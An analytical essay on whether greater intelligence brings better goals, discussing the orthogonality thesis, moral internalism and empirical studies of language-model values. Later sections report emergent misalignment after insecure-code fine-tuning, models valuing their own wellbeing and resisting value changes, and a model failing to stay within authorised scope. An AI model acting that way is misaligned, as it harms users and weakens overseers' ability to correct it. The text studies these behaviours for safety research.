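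Petersen is probably right that learning a complex goal involves reasoning about it, but his conclusion about ethics is less secure. A distinction can matter without being sharp, as the one between day and night does. If there is no sharp line between the machine's goals and everyone else's, there may also be none between its present goals and its own future ones, and it could respond by caring less about its future instead of more about other people. Coherence is no basis for choosing between these responses, or between the two weightings in the library example. A system that learned its goals from people might well end up with humane ones, but mainly because it started with human concerns, since making cruel concerns coherent would not make them kind.

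In "Fully Autonomous AI" (2020), Wolfhart Totschnig argued that a general AI might well change its final goal as it developed its understanding of the world. He noted that AI researchers call a system autonomous if it can pursue a fixed goal without human guidance, whereas philosophers usually mean the capacity to choose one's own goal or principle. Most writers on the long-term risks of AI think a machine could not be autonomous in the philosophers' sense, because changing its final goal would work against that goal. Totschnig replied that this reasoning depends on doubtful assumptions about what goals and values are.

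People's goals sometimes change in this way. For example, a woman may devote her life to doing God's will and then come to believe there is no God. She can no longer pursue the goal as she understood it, and she can't decide what to do next by asking what God wants. She may decide she had really cared about helping the poor, or about belonging to something larger than herself, and either could be a reasonable continuation of her earlier life.

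A defender of goal preservation can answer that a machine would foresee such changes and plan how to express its goal in new concepts. That might be easy for a goal about paperclips, since learning that a paperclip is mostly empty space does not make it harder to count. But a goal such as justice or a good library might carry over in several ways that are equally faithful to the original. Totschnig gives a good reason to expect some final goals to change as an agent learns more, but his argument does not show that they would change for the better.

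### Where revision would stop

At Armstrong's suggestion, Häggström pictures an agent's goal as a point that moves through the space of possible goals as the agent revises it. The point could stop almost anywhere if agents could keep more or less any goal indefinitely, but in only one place if every sufficiently intelligent agent would discover and follow one true morality. It might also move forever, or there might be some intermediate number of places where it could stop.

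On the intermediate case, one reader in the online discussion expected a system that could revise its goals to keep doing so until it reached a goal that survived its own reflection. According to a comment on the same page, there might be several such goals, since a consistent egoist and a consistent altruist could both be stable. An American nationalist and a Chinese nationalist might also become far more intelligent without changing sides, because history rather than argument decided which country each preferred. Other positions might be unstable. For example, people who care equally about everyone but eat meat might find on reflection that they had to give up one or the other. According to another comment, agents may also stop revising their goals because they are stuck, as people get set in their ways.

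In the intermediate case, reflection would eliminate some goals, but the goals an agent ended up with would still depend on those it started with. The paperclip maker would keep its goal, because that goal is precise and the agent has no other goal that could conflict with it. A library program with a dozen vague concerns would probably change, and its designers could not assume that whatever goal they gave it would last. Häggström thinks the designers' main task would be to work out which stable goals were good for people, and to start the system with a goal that would lead it to one of them.

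## Whether knowing what is right would change what an agent does

If there is one true morality, and every sufficiently intelligent agent would discover and follow it, then it hardly matters which goal a machine starts with. Häggström calls this possibility the "Moral Realism Tall Order". It requires three claims, all of which philosophers dispute:

1. There are moral truths that do not depend on what anyone thinks or wants (moral realism).
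2. Any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn these truths.
3. Any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows these truths will act on them (a strong form of moral internalism).

Häggström had already discussed moral realism in *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2019), as one of four possible weaknesses in Omohundro and Bostrom's account of what machines would want. He calls the second claim "cognitivism", though philosophers normally use that word for the view that moral judgements are beliefs, which can be true or false.

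The argument fails if any one of the claims is false. If there are no moral truths, the machine has nothing to discover. There might also be moral truths that it could not learn. Perhaps only a creature that has felt pain can understand what is bad about it, so a machine that felt nothing could read every medical textbook and still not understand. Or a machine built to make paperclips might know that it is wrong to kill people for the iron in their blood, but ignore this because it has no bearing on its goal.

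Bostrom thought his orthogonality thesis could hold even if some beliefs move people to act without any desire. An agent might have desires strong enough to outweigh such a belief, or it might never acquire the belief. Its mind might even be so alien that it contained nothing like beliefs and desires. In *Superintelligence 9*, an online discussion of the thesis, one reader found such a mind hard to imagine. The same reader thought it hard to refute the claim that high intelligence may not bring true beliefs on the subjects we would like. But if people can learn moral truths, a machine that surpassed them in every other kind of inquiry should be able to as well, unless learning them takes something besides intelligence.

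### Kant or Hume

In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers pointed out that how very intelligent machines turn out might depend on whether Hume or Kant was right about reason and values. If Hume was right, a machine could have any values, however intelligent and rational it was. If Kant was right, some values are more rational than others, and a sufficiently intelligent machine might reject the values its designers gave it. That would make the machine harder to control. But Kant also thought a fully rational being would be fully moral, so rapid growth in machine intelligence might bring rapid growth in machine morality. Chalmers leaned towards Hume but was not certain.

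A Kantian can defend all three of Häggström's claims together. If moral truths are requirements of reason, a good enough reasoner can work them out, and following them is part of being rational. But this defense depends on what "rational" means. Chalmers noted that intelligence and rationality may diverge, and that Kant's kind of rationality may already include morality. If it does, we can't infer from a machine's skill at physics or planning that it will be moral. Korsgaard's attempt to derive moral requirements from agency has the same limitation, since a capable machine need not be an agent in her sense.

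Häggström's third claim is the one that Hume thought nobody could prove, and moral realism does not establish it. A person could firmly believe in moral truths and still think that they motivate only creatures with something like human sympathy.

### How many philosophers accept the claims

Dung observes that the argument's premises are reasonably popular. He cites the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, which Chalmers ran with David Bourget, and gives the results for specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is. PhilPeople's *Survey Results* gives the results for all respondents. Moral externalism, in the table below, is the view that a person can sincerely judge an act to be right yet have no motive to do it.

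| Accept or lean towards | Metaethicists, according to Dung | All respondents, according to PhilPeople |
|---|---|---|
| Moral realism | 65.35% | 62.07% |
| Moral anti-realism | 25.88% | 26.12% |
| Moral internalism | 41.18% | 41.01% |
| Moral externalism | 44.80% | 39.33% |

Metaethicists and philosophers as a whole give similar answers on realism. On moral motivation, metaethicists slightly favour externalism, while philosophers as a whole slightly favour internalism. The shares for rival views and "other" answers can add up to more than 100 per cent because respondents could favour more than one answer.

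The argument requires both realism and internalism, and the table does not show how many metaethicists accept both. If the same metaethicists answered both questions, the share could be as low as 6.5 per cent (65.35 + 41.18 − 100) or as high as 41.2 per cent. It would be about 27 per cent if the two views were independent (0.6535 × 0.4118). But Dung thinks being a realist clearly makes someone more likely to be an externalist, which would put the share below 27 per cent.

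The easiest explanation of why moral judgements move people is that they express what people care about, as cheering expresses support for a team. But cheers are not true or false, so this explanation leaves no obvious place for moral truths. A realist who is also an internalist has to explain how someone can be moved just by recognising a fact. Smith called the difficulty of fitting these ideas together "the moral problem" in his 1994 book about it.

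Perhaps few of the people who accept both views accept them in the form the argument requires, since "internalism" on a questionnaire covers weak versions as well as strong ones. According to PhilPeople's *Moral motivation*, 11.69 per cent of those who answered were undecided and 6.30 per cent thought the question too unclear to answer. Between 2009 and 2020, in comparable departments, the share choosing only internalism fell from 34.91 to 29.63 per cent, while the share choosing only externalism rose from 29.75 to 33.18 per cent.

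The figures also do not cover Häggström's second claim. In the survey, 69.25 per cent of respondents favoured cognitivism in the usual sense. A person can think that moral judgements are true or false without thinking that every intelligent being could find out which. Dung says only that moral scepticism plays a minor role in current debates. A survey of philosophers cannot show whether any of these views is true, but it does suggest that anyone who relies on the argument for safety is relying on a combination of views that most specialists probably reject.

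### Dung's amoralist

Many internalists claim only that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational. A machine need not be psychologically normal, and whether it would have to be practically rational in the relevant sense is the question that divided Hume and Kant. Others allow that stronger motives can outweigh the moral one. Suppose that killing everyone in a town would give a paperclip maker 1,000 extra clips, and that its moral motive is just strong enough to make it give up ten clips. The machine would kill them even though it sincerely judges that killing them is wrong and has a real motive not to.

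Dung sets these weaker views aside and grants the strong one, that anyone who sincerely judges that she morally ought to do something necessarily has some motive to do it. He argues that even this does not make a superintelligence safe, because internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement and gives no basis for predicting how studying philosophy would affect a machine.

His argument relies on the amoralist, a person who understands morality well in theory but does not care about it. Imagine a professor who writes the best papers in her field on the ethics of promising and gives students excellent advice on their dilemmas. She breaks her own promises whenever it suits her, without any reluctance. Externalists say she knows this is wrong and is unmoved, so internalism must be false.

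Strong internalists can agree that such a professor could exist. They deny only that she sincerely judges it wrong to break promises. She may use "wrong" to mean what other people call wrong, or she may never have properly acquired the concept. Either way, as Dung points out, her failure has nothing to do with a lack of intelligence. She fails to make moral judgements because the sentences she utters do not motivate her.

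A machine could be like the professor. Dung imagines a superintelligence that says "killing is wrong" and then, without hesitation, turns everyone into paperclips. Strong internalism is consistent with this as long as we add that the machine was not making a sincere moral judgement, which Dung says "is not comforting".

Dung's reply works by casting doubt on whether the machine would really know that killing is wrong. Internalism would rule out the killing if the machine were guaranteed to know this. Häggström's second claim was that any sufficiently intelligent agent could learn such things, but a machine that makes no sincere moral judgement presumably has not learned them. "Knowing what is right" has an undemanding sense, in which the professor knows what is right, and intelligence plausibly brings that kind of knowledge. It also has a demanding sense that includes being moved, and nothing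 in the argument shows that intelligence brings that. The argument is persuasive only if one uses the undemanding sense when asking whether a machine would know what is right, and the demanding sense when asking whether it would act accordingly.

Armstrong's Oracle, an imaginary AI that only answers questions, is a concrete example of the same difficulty. In *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics*, he declines to discuss moral realism because nobody can currently settle it by observation, and his question about motivation is mainly empirical. But the two subjects are connected, because if strong internalism is true, an Oracle that sincerely judged a plan wrong would have a motive against it and might refuse to explain how to carry it out. Someone who relies on Häggström's three claims must therefore say that nobody could build an Oracle that answered ethical questions superbly and had no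 moral motives. The strong internalist has no reason to say this, because she can describe the Oracle as she describes the professor.

People sometimes change their lives after hearing a moral argument, as when someone gives up meat after reading about slaughterhouses. A Humean will say that she already cared about suffering but had not known how much of it there was. Dung, answering a similar objection about people who revise their goals, suggests that people's real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. Hunger strikers make this less convincing, because they act against the drive for food for something they believe in, even if they still feel hungry. His other suggestion, that people and machines may simply differ in this respect, seems safer.

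### Whether such a machine would be missing a truth

If strong internalism is true, the killing machine lacks a moral concept that most adults have. That sounds like an intellectual shortcoming, and it would be odd to call a mind superior to ours in every respect if it could not think a thought that we can. Whether this is a gap in its intelligence depends on whether it fails to grasp some truth.

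Smith compared the amoralist to a person blind from birth who wears a device that tells her the colours of things. She calls ripe tomatoes red and never makes a mistake, but many people would hesitate to say that she fully understands what "red" means. A realist can say something similar about the machine. It knows how much killing hurts, how many years of life it takes, how the relatives grieve and that people call it wrong, but it does not see that any of this counts against killing. If the realist is right that it does count, there is a truth the machine has not grasped, even though it can produce the sentence that states it.

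The realist's best support comes from ordinary logic. In Lewis Carroll's 1895 dialogue, a tortoise accepts two premises and agrees that if they are true, a certain conclusion must be too, but he still does not accept the conclusion. Giving him more premises does not help, because he treats each as one more sentence to agree with. He seems not to understand something, and drawing the conclusion would be part of understanding it. If we count that as a failure of intelligence, the realist can ask why we should not say the same of someone who agrees that an act is wrong but does not see that as a reason not to do it.

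A Humean will answer that the machine lacks a concern, not a truth. Suppose it reports that the town library has burned down. It can learn to say "alas" at the right moments, but it can't say the word sincerely unless it regrets the fire. Nobody would conclude from this that it had missed a fact about the fire. The Humean thinks that a moral judgement, without the concern, contains either nothing that could be true or false or only an ordinary fact that the machine already knows.

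She can also argue that the machine differs from the tortoise. An agent that never drew conclusions could not predict anything or carry out a plan, so it would fail at every task. The machine's only supposed failure is its indifference to what is wrong, and whether that indifference is an intellectual failure is what the two sides dispute. The realist can fairly reply that this argument treats prediction and planning as the test of intelligence, which is also in dispute.

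The Humean denies that intelligence must lead to good conduct, either because there are no moral truths or because knowing them need not motivate anyone. A realist who accepts strong internalism can hold that there are moral truths and that knowing them must motivate, but then she has to admit that an agent could be superb at prediction and planning and still not know what is right. The machine is no less dangerous on either view, and to that extent Dung's reply succeeds.

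His case is weaker if the question is what intelligence includes. He says that the amoralist's failure to make moral judgements is independent of her intelligence, which is true if intelligence is skill at reaching goals. But a realist who is also a strong internalist should think that the professor and the machine are ignorant of something important. Such a realist has reason to say that an instrumental definition leaves out a kind of understanding, since a machine could get the highest possible score without it. She would then have to explain how anyone acquires this understanding. If it comes from upbringing or from having been hurt, as Aristotle's remarks about experience might suggest, the machine will not gain it by getting better at everything else.

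### Whether moral truth would favour human survival

Häggström is sceptical about the three claims but thinks it prudent to give some probability to all three being true. Suppose someone who ignored the claims would put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10 per cent. If she gives them a one-in-five chance of all being true, and their truth would remove the danger completely, her estimate falls to 8 per cent. With these numbers it cannot fall further, because the calculation already assumes that the true morality would want human beings to survive.

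Knowing what is right might not change what an agent does. Häggström recalls a case from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) in which the true morality is hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that we should maximize pleasure minus suffering. A superintelligence that followed it would want to turn all the matter it could reach into "hedonium", whatever arrangement of matter produces the most pleasure per kilogram per second. Human brains are very unlikely to be that arrangement, so the machine would kill everyone. Few philosophers accept this exact view, though 30.56 per cent of respondents to the PhilPapers survey accepted or leaned towards consequentialism, the broader family of theories on which whether an act is right depends on its results.

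If hedonistic utilitarianism were true but machines did not automatically follow the true morality, the designers would have to choose between what was best for humanity and what was best overall. Bostrom suggested turning almost the whole accessible universe into hedonium but keeping the Milky Way for people and animals, which would still leave a hundred billion galaxies for pleasure. The designers could make this compromise only because the machine would accept whatever values they gave it. A machine that discovered the true morality and was bound to follow it would have no reason to spare the Milky Way.

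A blog post published by Oxford University Press (2015) raises the similar worry that machines designed to be friendly might one day realise that human beings do not matter, and reluctantly set them aside for some higher purpose. It concludes that trying to make a machine friendly could leave us worse off than leaving it alone. That does not obviously follow. If reason leads every superintelligence to the same values, it will do so whether or not anyone tried to make the machine friendly. The attempt could backfire, though, if the designers tried to make the machine friendly by making it respond to moral reasons that it would otherwise have ignored.

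Müller and Cannon allow that morality might call for human extinction but think this would undermine the point of calling extinction a "risk". Dung says in a footnote that if extinction really were morally good, we probably ought not to resist it. But he too quickly infers what people must accept from what would be best. If a surgeon could save five patients by killing a healthy visitor for his organs, some philosophers think the result would be better, but very few of them think the visitor ought not to resist.

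## What present AI systems show about ability and ends

Nobody has built a superintelligence whose conduct could settle these arguments, but researchers have begun to measure what existing AI systems favour, and these systems vary widely in ability. If ability brings particular ends with it, there should be some sign of this in how the systems learn and in how more capable systems differ from less capable ones.

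### Skill at almost any reward

Dung concludes that a system's final goal and its skill are independent, because reinforcement learning can make a system excel at more or less any reward function. For example, someone could use the same method to train one copy of a library program to raise the number of loans and another to lower it, probably with equal success. Dung mentions a few limits, such as that a system learns badly if rewards come too rarely. But he thinks that even a large model capable of very sophisticated processing can learn to pursue a high score in a video game.

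This inference treats the reward a system learned from as its goal. On Dung's modest notion of goals, to say that a system has a goal is to describe a pattern in its behaviour, so the inference is natural while the system stays where it was trained but less safe elsewhere. Suppose the program learned in a town where readers borrowed every thriller it bought. In a town that dislikes thrillers, it might keep buying them, and an observer would then say that its goal was to buy thrillers, not to increase loans. People can train a system to be good at earning almost any reward, but it doesn't quite follow that they can give it almost any goal.

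Dung left open whether such varied rewards could also produce broad real-world ability. This matters because the most broadly able systems did not get their abilities from an arbitrary reward. Large language models first learned to predict enormous amounts of human writing, and companies then adjusted them with reinforcement learning. Dung also notes Butlin's claim that a system trained purely by supervised learning, in which it learns to reproduce given examples, cannot have goals. Dung's argument is therefore more convincing for narrow programs such as game players than for the systems that come closest to general ability.

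### Learning about the world with other people

Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, gives a reason to expect broad ability to be different. He takes general intelligence to be open-ended problem-solving, and observes that people do most of this together, by exchanging information with strangers, holding themselves to shared rules and building institutions that outlast them. He therefore suspects that learning about the world and moral learning have a common root.

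Railton's evidence comes partly from child development. Infants learn a language mostly by listening, with little instruction, and they learn about people in a similar way. By nine months they can tell what someone is trying to do, and later they grasp that other people may want or believe different things. Three- and four-year-olds will question an adult's rule if they think it unfair or needlessly harmful. Railton suggests that general-purpose learning might let an artificial system pick out what matters ethically in a situation, as it already lets such systems pick out a language's grammar without anyone explaining it to them.

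Railton also cites research on psychopaths, who tend to have serious deficits in attention and self-control and to be poor at foreseeing bad outcomes, including for themselves. People with "Machiavellian" personalities are a harder case, because they can be quite intelligent and do well for years by exploiting others. Railton answers that exploiting a community of inquirers is different from building and sustaining one. If self-driving cars shared their driving data, they would all become safer than if each used its data to gain an advantage over the rest.

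The research on psychopaths does not show that losing moral sensitivity causes the other deficits, because one underlying impairment could produce them all. The point about communities is stronger, but a machine could learn from what a community has written without helping to sustain it. A thousand copies of a paperclip maker could share data with perfect honesty, because they would all have the same goal, and still give no weight to anyone else's interests.

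Railton thinks a machine could respond to people's situations without having human feelings, if it became skilled at modelling their states of mind and gave intrinsic weight to their goals when choosing what to do. A defender of the orthogonality thesis will say that giving weight to people's goals is an end, which does not come with the ability to model their minds. Railton hypothesizes that the two develop together in practice. This may be true of children because they depend on the people they are learning about.

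### Aaronson's large angle

In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, a blog post he wrote while working on safety at OpenAI, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson accepts that a superintelligence could care only about paperclips, just as some brilliant people care mostly about heroin. But he thinks that when intelligence and goals diverge this much, someone has normally made an effort to separate them. He therefore rejects what he calls the practical version of the orthogonality thesis and believes at most in a "Pretty Large Angle Thesis". If the angle is taken literally, moving along one of two perpendicular axes brings no movement along the other, but at 80 degrees, a hundred steps towards greater intelligence would also be roughly seventeen steps towards better goals.

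Aaronson's main reason is that education has improved people's goals as well as their ability to reach them. He credits it with widening their sympathies and helping to end slavery. He argues that anyone who thinks knowledge makes people morally better cannot also think it has no bearing on what they want. He calls the Second World War a civilisation-sized test of the thesis, and says that the more moral side attracted more of the best scientists, while most of the academics who became Nazis were mediocrities.

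The war is a poor test because many of the scientists Aaronson lists were Jewish, and so had reason to oppose the Nazis whatever their intelligence had taught them about ethics. The example of education is stronger, but the people whose goals it improved already had some sympathy for others. For a Humean, learning about distant suffering extended a concern they already had. Dung discusses the scientists and repeats his reply that a machine could know which goal is better without adopting it. Aaronson can accept that this is possible, since his claim is about what usually happens. Whether a system adopts the better goal then depends on the concerns it starts with, and a language model has been trained on a great deal of human writing.

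### Values learned from human writing

Francis Heylighen argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to language models, because they learn facts and values from the same texts by the same method and don't store them separately. A model that continues the words "Killing innocent people is" will almost certainly add something like "wrong", because people would finish the sentence that way. Heylighen thinks a model asked to design a system that maximises paperclip production will never suggest using human flesh, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step.

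Heylighen adds that an agent that separated its knowledge from its values could not cope with the real world. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn, and a game lasts about 60 turns, so there are roughly 30<sup>60</sup>, or 4 × 10<sup>88</sup>, possible sequences. A 500-word answer from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10<sup>2000</sup> forms. No computer could score them all against a utility function. Philosophers and AI researchers use the term "frame problem" for the difficulty of knowing what to ignore. According to Heylighen, people solve it because their many values direct their attention to what is relevant, and language models solve it by borrowing those values.

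Heylighen's chess example counts against him, however. Chess programs do not examine 4 × 10<sup>88</sup> sequences either. They use learned or programmed rules to judge which positions look promising, and those rules serve only to help them win. A single goal can therefore guide attention, at least in chess. Heylighen could reply that the real world is much less orderly, and he may be right that one simple goal could not teach a system what to notice there. Dung left open whether it could, and the impossibility of checking every sequence does not settle the question.

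Learning from human writing also gives a model more than one set of values. People write about poisonings and frauds, and a model that predicts text well must be able to continue both a villain's speech and a judge's. Heylighen acknowledges that companies use human feedback and other training to make the models more reliably ethical. The models' good conduct may therefore depend more on that later training than on the values they absorbed along with their knowledge of the world. If so, further training should be able to undo the good conduct without making the models much less capable.

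### Emergent misalignment

An experiment that Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025, and later published in *Nature*, suggests that it can. They fine-tuned language models that already behaved well, which means they trained the finished models further on a small set of examples. These were about 6,000 examples of an assistant writing computer code with security flaws and not telling the user. The examples contained no opinions about people or politics.

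The fine-tuned models wrote insecure code, as expected, but they also behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code. Some said that AI should enslave humans, or gave dangerous advice. On eight selected questions, the fine-tuned version of OpenAI's GPT-4o gave such answers about 20 per cent of the time, while the original never did. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which builds on this work, the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model made for programming.

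Betley and colleagues also trained models on secure code, and others on insecure code that the user had requested as teaching material. Neither produced the effect. The second comparison is more instructive because those models learned to write the same kind of flawed code, but for a different apparent purpose.

The result shows that a model's conduct can become much worse without any loss of ability large enough to explain it, since 6,000 examples of bad code can hardly have made a model forget what cruelty is. This gives the orthogonality thesis some support, and makes Heylighen's confidence that a model would never suggest certain things look too strong. But a narrow change also spread in these models, which shows that a model's ends may be closely connected with one another. The orthogonality thesis is about how ends relate to ability, and does not address whether someone can change one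 end and leave the rest alone.

The altered models gave ordinary answers most of the time, even to questions chosen to bring out the effect, so it would be a mistake to think they had a new final goal of causing harm, as a paperclip maker has the goal of making paperclips. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* treats the change as an erosion of the models' earlier safety training. On that account, fine-tuning removed a restraint rather than supplying a purpose, though either would make a model less safe to use.

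### Preferences that fit together

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for ends more directly. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They gave pairs of these descriptions to 23 language models, 18 open and 5 proprietary, and asked which outcome each model would prefer, with "A" and "B" as the only allowed answers. They repeated each question with the options swapped, so that a model that always answered "A" would be counted as indifferent.

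They then tried to fit a utility function to each model's answers. Because models do not always answer the same question in the same way, they gave each outcome an average utility, μ, and a variance, σ², which measures how much its utility fluctuates. The probability that a model prefers outcome x to outcome y is then

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. Suppose that longer library hours have an average utility of 1 and a parrot has 0, and that both have a variance of 1. The value in the outer brackets is 1/√2, or about 0.71, so the model should choose the longer hours about 76 per cent of the time. If one set of utilities predicts nearly all of a model's choices, its preferences are coherent in the sense that they follow a single ranking.

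The fit improved with model size. Larger models were more decisive and seldom preferred x to y, y to z and z to x. The largest did so in fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples. Larger models' utilities for gambles were also closer to the expected utility of the possible results. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

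These results concern the form of the models' preferences, and an agent that wanted only paperclips would pass every test. Another finding concerns their content: more capable models had more similar utilities. Mazeika and colleagues think the likely cause is that companies train their models on overlapping data. Models that learn more from the same data might come to agree more. The similarity could also be evidence that ability brings particular ends with it. To separate the two explanations, somebody would have to train equally capable models on very different writing.

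The models also did not agree on ends that most people would approve of. Mazeika and colleagues compared GPT-4o's utilities for different numbers of lives and calculated that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. However, larger models were generally more opposed to gaining power by force.

Mazeika and colleagues' second finding, on goal preservation, is that larger models were more averse to outcomes in which their strong preferences would later be reversed. Omohundro and Bostrom predicted roughly this for capable agents. But people also write that they would hate to lose their deepest values, and a model could have picked up the attitude from such writing. Mazeika and colleagues add that the result does not show present models actively resisting changes to their values.

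### Doubts about the measurements

Critics soon questioned whether the answers revealed values. Mazeika and colleagues had described the options as "observations about the state of the world". A model might take this as a question about which option is more newsworthy. It might then choose receiving thirty dollars over ten people surviving an illness, because people survive illnesses every day. When one reader reworded the question in 2025 and ran the test again, GPT-4o's preferences between nationalities became much weaker.

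In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) raised a similar worry about surveys of models' cultural values. These surveys assume that the answers reflect the model rather than the survey's set-up, and that answers on a few issues predict answers on others. They tested these assumptions and found that the surveys had significant limitations. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) describes a continuing division between researchers who treat a model as having stable values and those who find that its values shift with the set-up.

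Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, devised a harder test. They point out that anyone can fit a utility function to a fixed list of choices, but coherent values should also extend to new cases. A model that prefers A to B should normally still do so when A has more of what made it attractive. They took statements from *Utility Engineering* and made each into a ladder by writing three weaker and three stronger versions. For example, a ladder might run from a library that opens one evening a week to one that opens every evening. After checking the ladders with another AI model, GPT-5.5, they kept 100 and compared every rung with 30 other statements, asking each question 20 times.

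A model passed a comparison if it chose each higher rung at least as often as any lower one. The table gives the share of comparisons passed by three models in OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family, from smallest to largest. Each model answered both with and without time to reason first.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
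| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The middle model was the most coherent under both conditions, so coherence did not simply rise with size. Reasoning helped every model, and the smallest model with reasoning did better than the largest without it. But the pass mark is an awkward measure, because one changed answer in twenty changes a rung's score by five percentage points and can fail the whole comparison. A model that always answered "A", on the other hand, would choose every rung exactly half the time and pass them all. Ajayi and colleagues therefore also measured whether the scores tended to rise.

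Other work from 2026 gives mixed evidence on whether models have consistent preferences. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeats the original method with seven newer models and four subjects, and the fitted utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices not used in fitting. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) finds a pattern in the choices that do not fit. Asked whom to sacrifice in a dilemma, one model chose a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. No single ranking can produce these choices. A committee can vote in a circle like this even when each member has a consistent ranking, and a model may similarly have absorbed several consistent rankings.

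These findings are compatible, because a ranking can predict most of a model's choices and still miss the others in a systematic way. But they leave in doubt whether a more capable model will have one settled set of ends, which is a premise of the arguments about paperclip makers. If present models are more like committees, the case for goal preservation applies to them less clearly, because they lack a single standard by which to reject a change.

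Of these results, the effect of reasoning comes closest to reflection on ends. The models made more coherent choices when given time to think, as Richardson's librarian did when she tested each idea of a good library against her other concerns. But a model with consistently cruel preferences could also pass the test. A model's conclusions in one conversation also normally have no effect on the next, because, as Heylighen notes, its internal settings stay fixed after training. A librarian who changed her mind about loans, by contrast, would still have her new end the next day.

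### Good answers and good conduct

Heylighen cites several studies to support his view that language models improve at moral reasoning as they improve at reasoning in general. He says recent chatbots handle difficult dilemmas well. This fits Railton's hypothesis, but as Myers and Everett noted, the improvement may come largely from companies' training rather than from ability.

A good answer to a dilemma also shows only that a model can produce one, which Dung's amoral professor could do too. To find out what a model's ends are, researchers have to look at how it acts, and that evidence is less encouraging. According to *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), one recent study found that different models state almost identical values, agreeing far more than people do, but often behave in ways that depart from those values. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) reports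 that when models choose between actions with uncertain results, the preferences inferred from their choices describe their later actions substantially better than the preferences they state. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* also reports a gap between fitted utilities and behaviour.

Such gaps need not mean that a model has hidden ends. It may fail to recognise that a value it states applies to its current task, as people often do. Either way, a developer cannot rely on the stated value. Reuters (September 2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal safety tests.

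### Reasons in Claude's constitution

Anthropic has tried to train values into its Claude models by explaining them. The constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, which it uses in training, describes at length the character and values it wants the models to have. The constitution contains a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping anyone make weapons that could kill large numbers of people. On most matters it relies on Claude's judgement rather than rules, and it gives reasons for what it asks. It also invites Claude to question and challenge it, and says that Anthropic wants to know if Claude comes to disagree after genuine reflection.

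The constitution limits this invitation by asking Claude to give very high priority to not undermining human oversight of AI, whether or not Claude accepts the arguments for doing so. Anthropic's reason is that training may have gone wrong in ways that neither the company nor Claude can detect, in which case Claude's own reflection could mislead it. So Claude may argue against this value but should keep to it even if it thinks it has won the argument.

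Anthropic's constitution for Claude says that a capable system can and should think about ends. This is some evidence of what one developer wants, and it counts against the worry that companies will build only machines that optimise the goals they are given. It is much harder to establish whether Claude has reasoned its way to any of its values. Anthropic admits in the constitution that training on it shapes Claude's endorsement of it, and so does not take that endorsement as strong evidence that the constitution is right.

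A model might write that it values honesty because people who rely on its answers often cannot check them. It may have adopted the value because it followed this argument. Or training may have made both the value and the statement more likely, without either depending on the other. The model would give the same answer in both cases, and might also behave the same way. Mazeika and colleagues could predict a model's utilities from its internal activity, which shows that the model represents a ranking but not how it arrived at one.

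Sometimes the history of a change shows that an argument didn't cause it. Nobody gave Betley's models an argument for cruelty, for example. When the history is less clear, researchers could give a model good and bad arguments for the same new value, matched for length and fluency, and see whether only the good ones changed its answers and actions. If so, the model would at least be responding to something that distinguishes good arguments from bad.

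A change in a model's values may be reasoned even if training caused it by teaching the model to respond to arguments of that kind. Upbringing and schooling teach people to respond to such arguments too, and we do not usually conclude that people never reason. To tell whether the model's change was reasoned, we would have to know whether it gave up the old value because of what was wrong with that value, and we cannot learn that from a record of its choices before and after the change.
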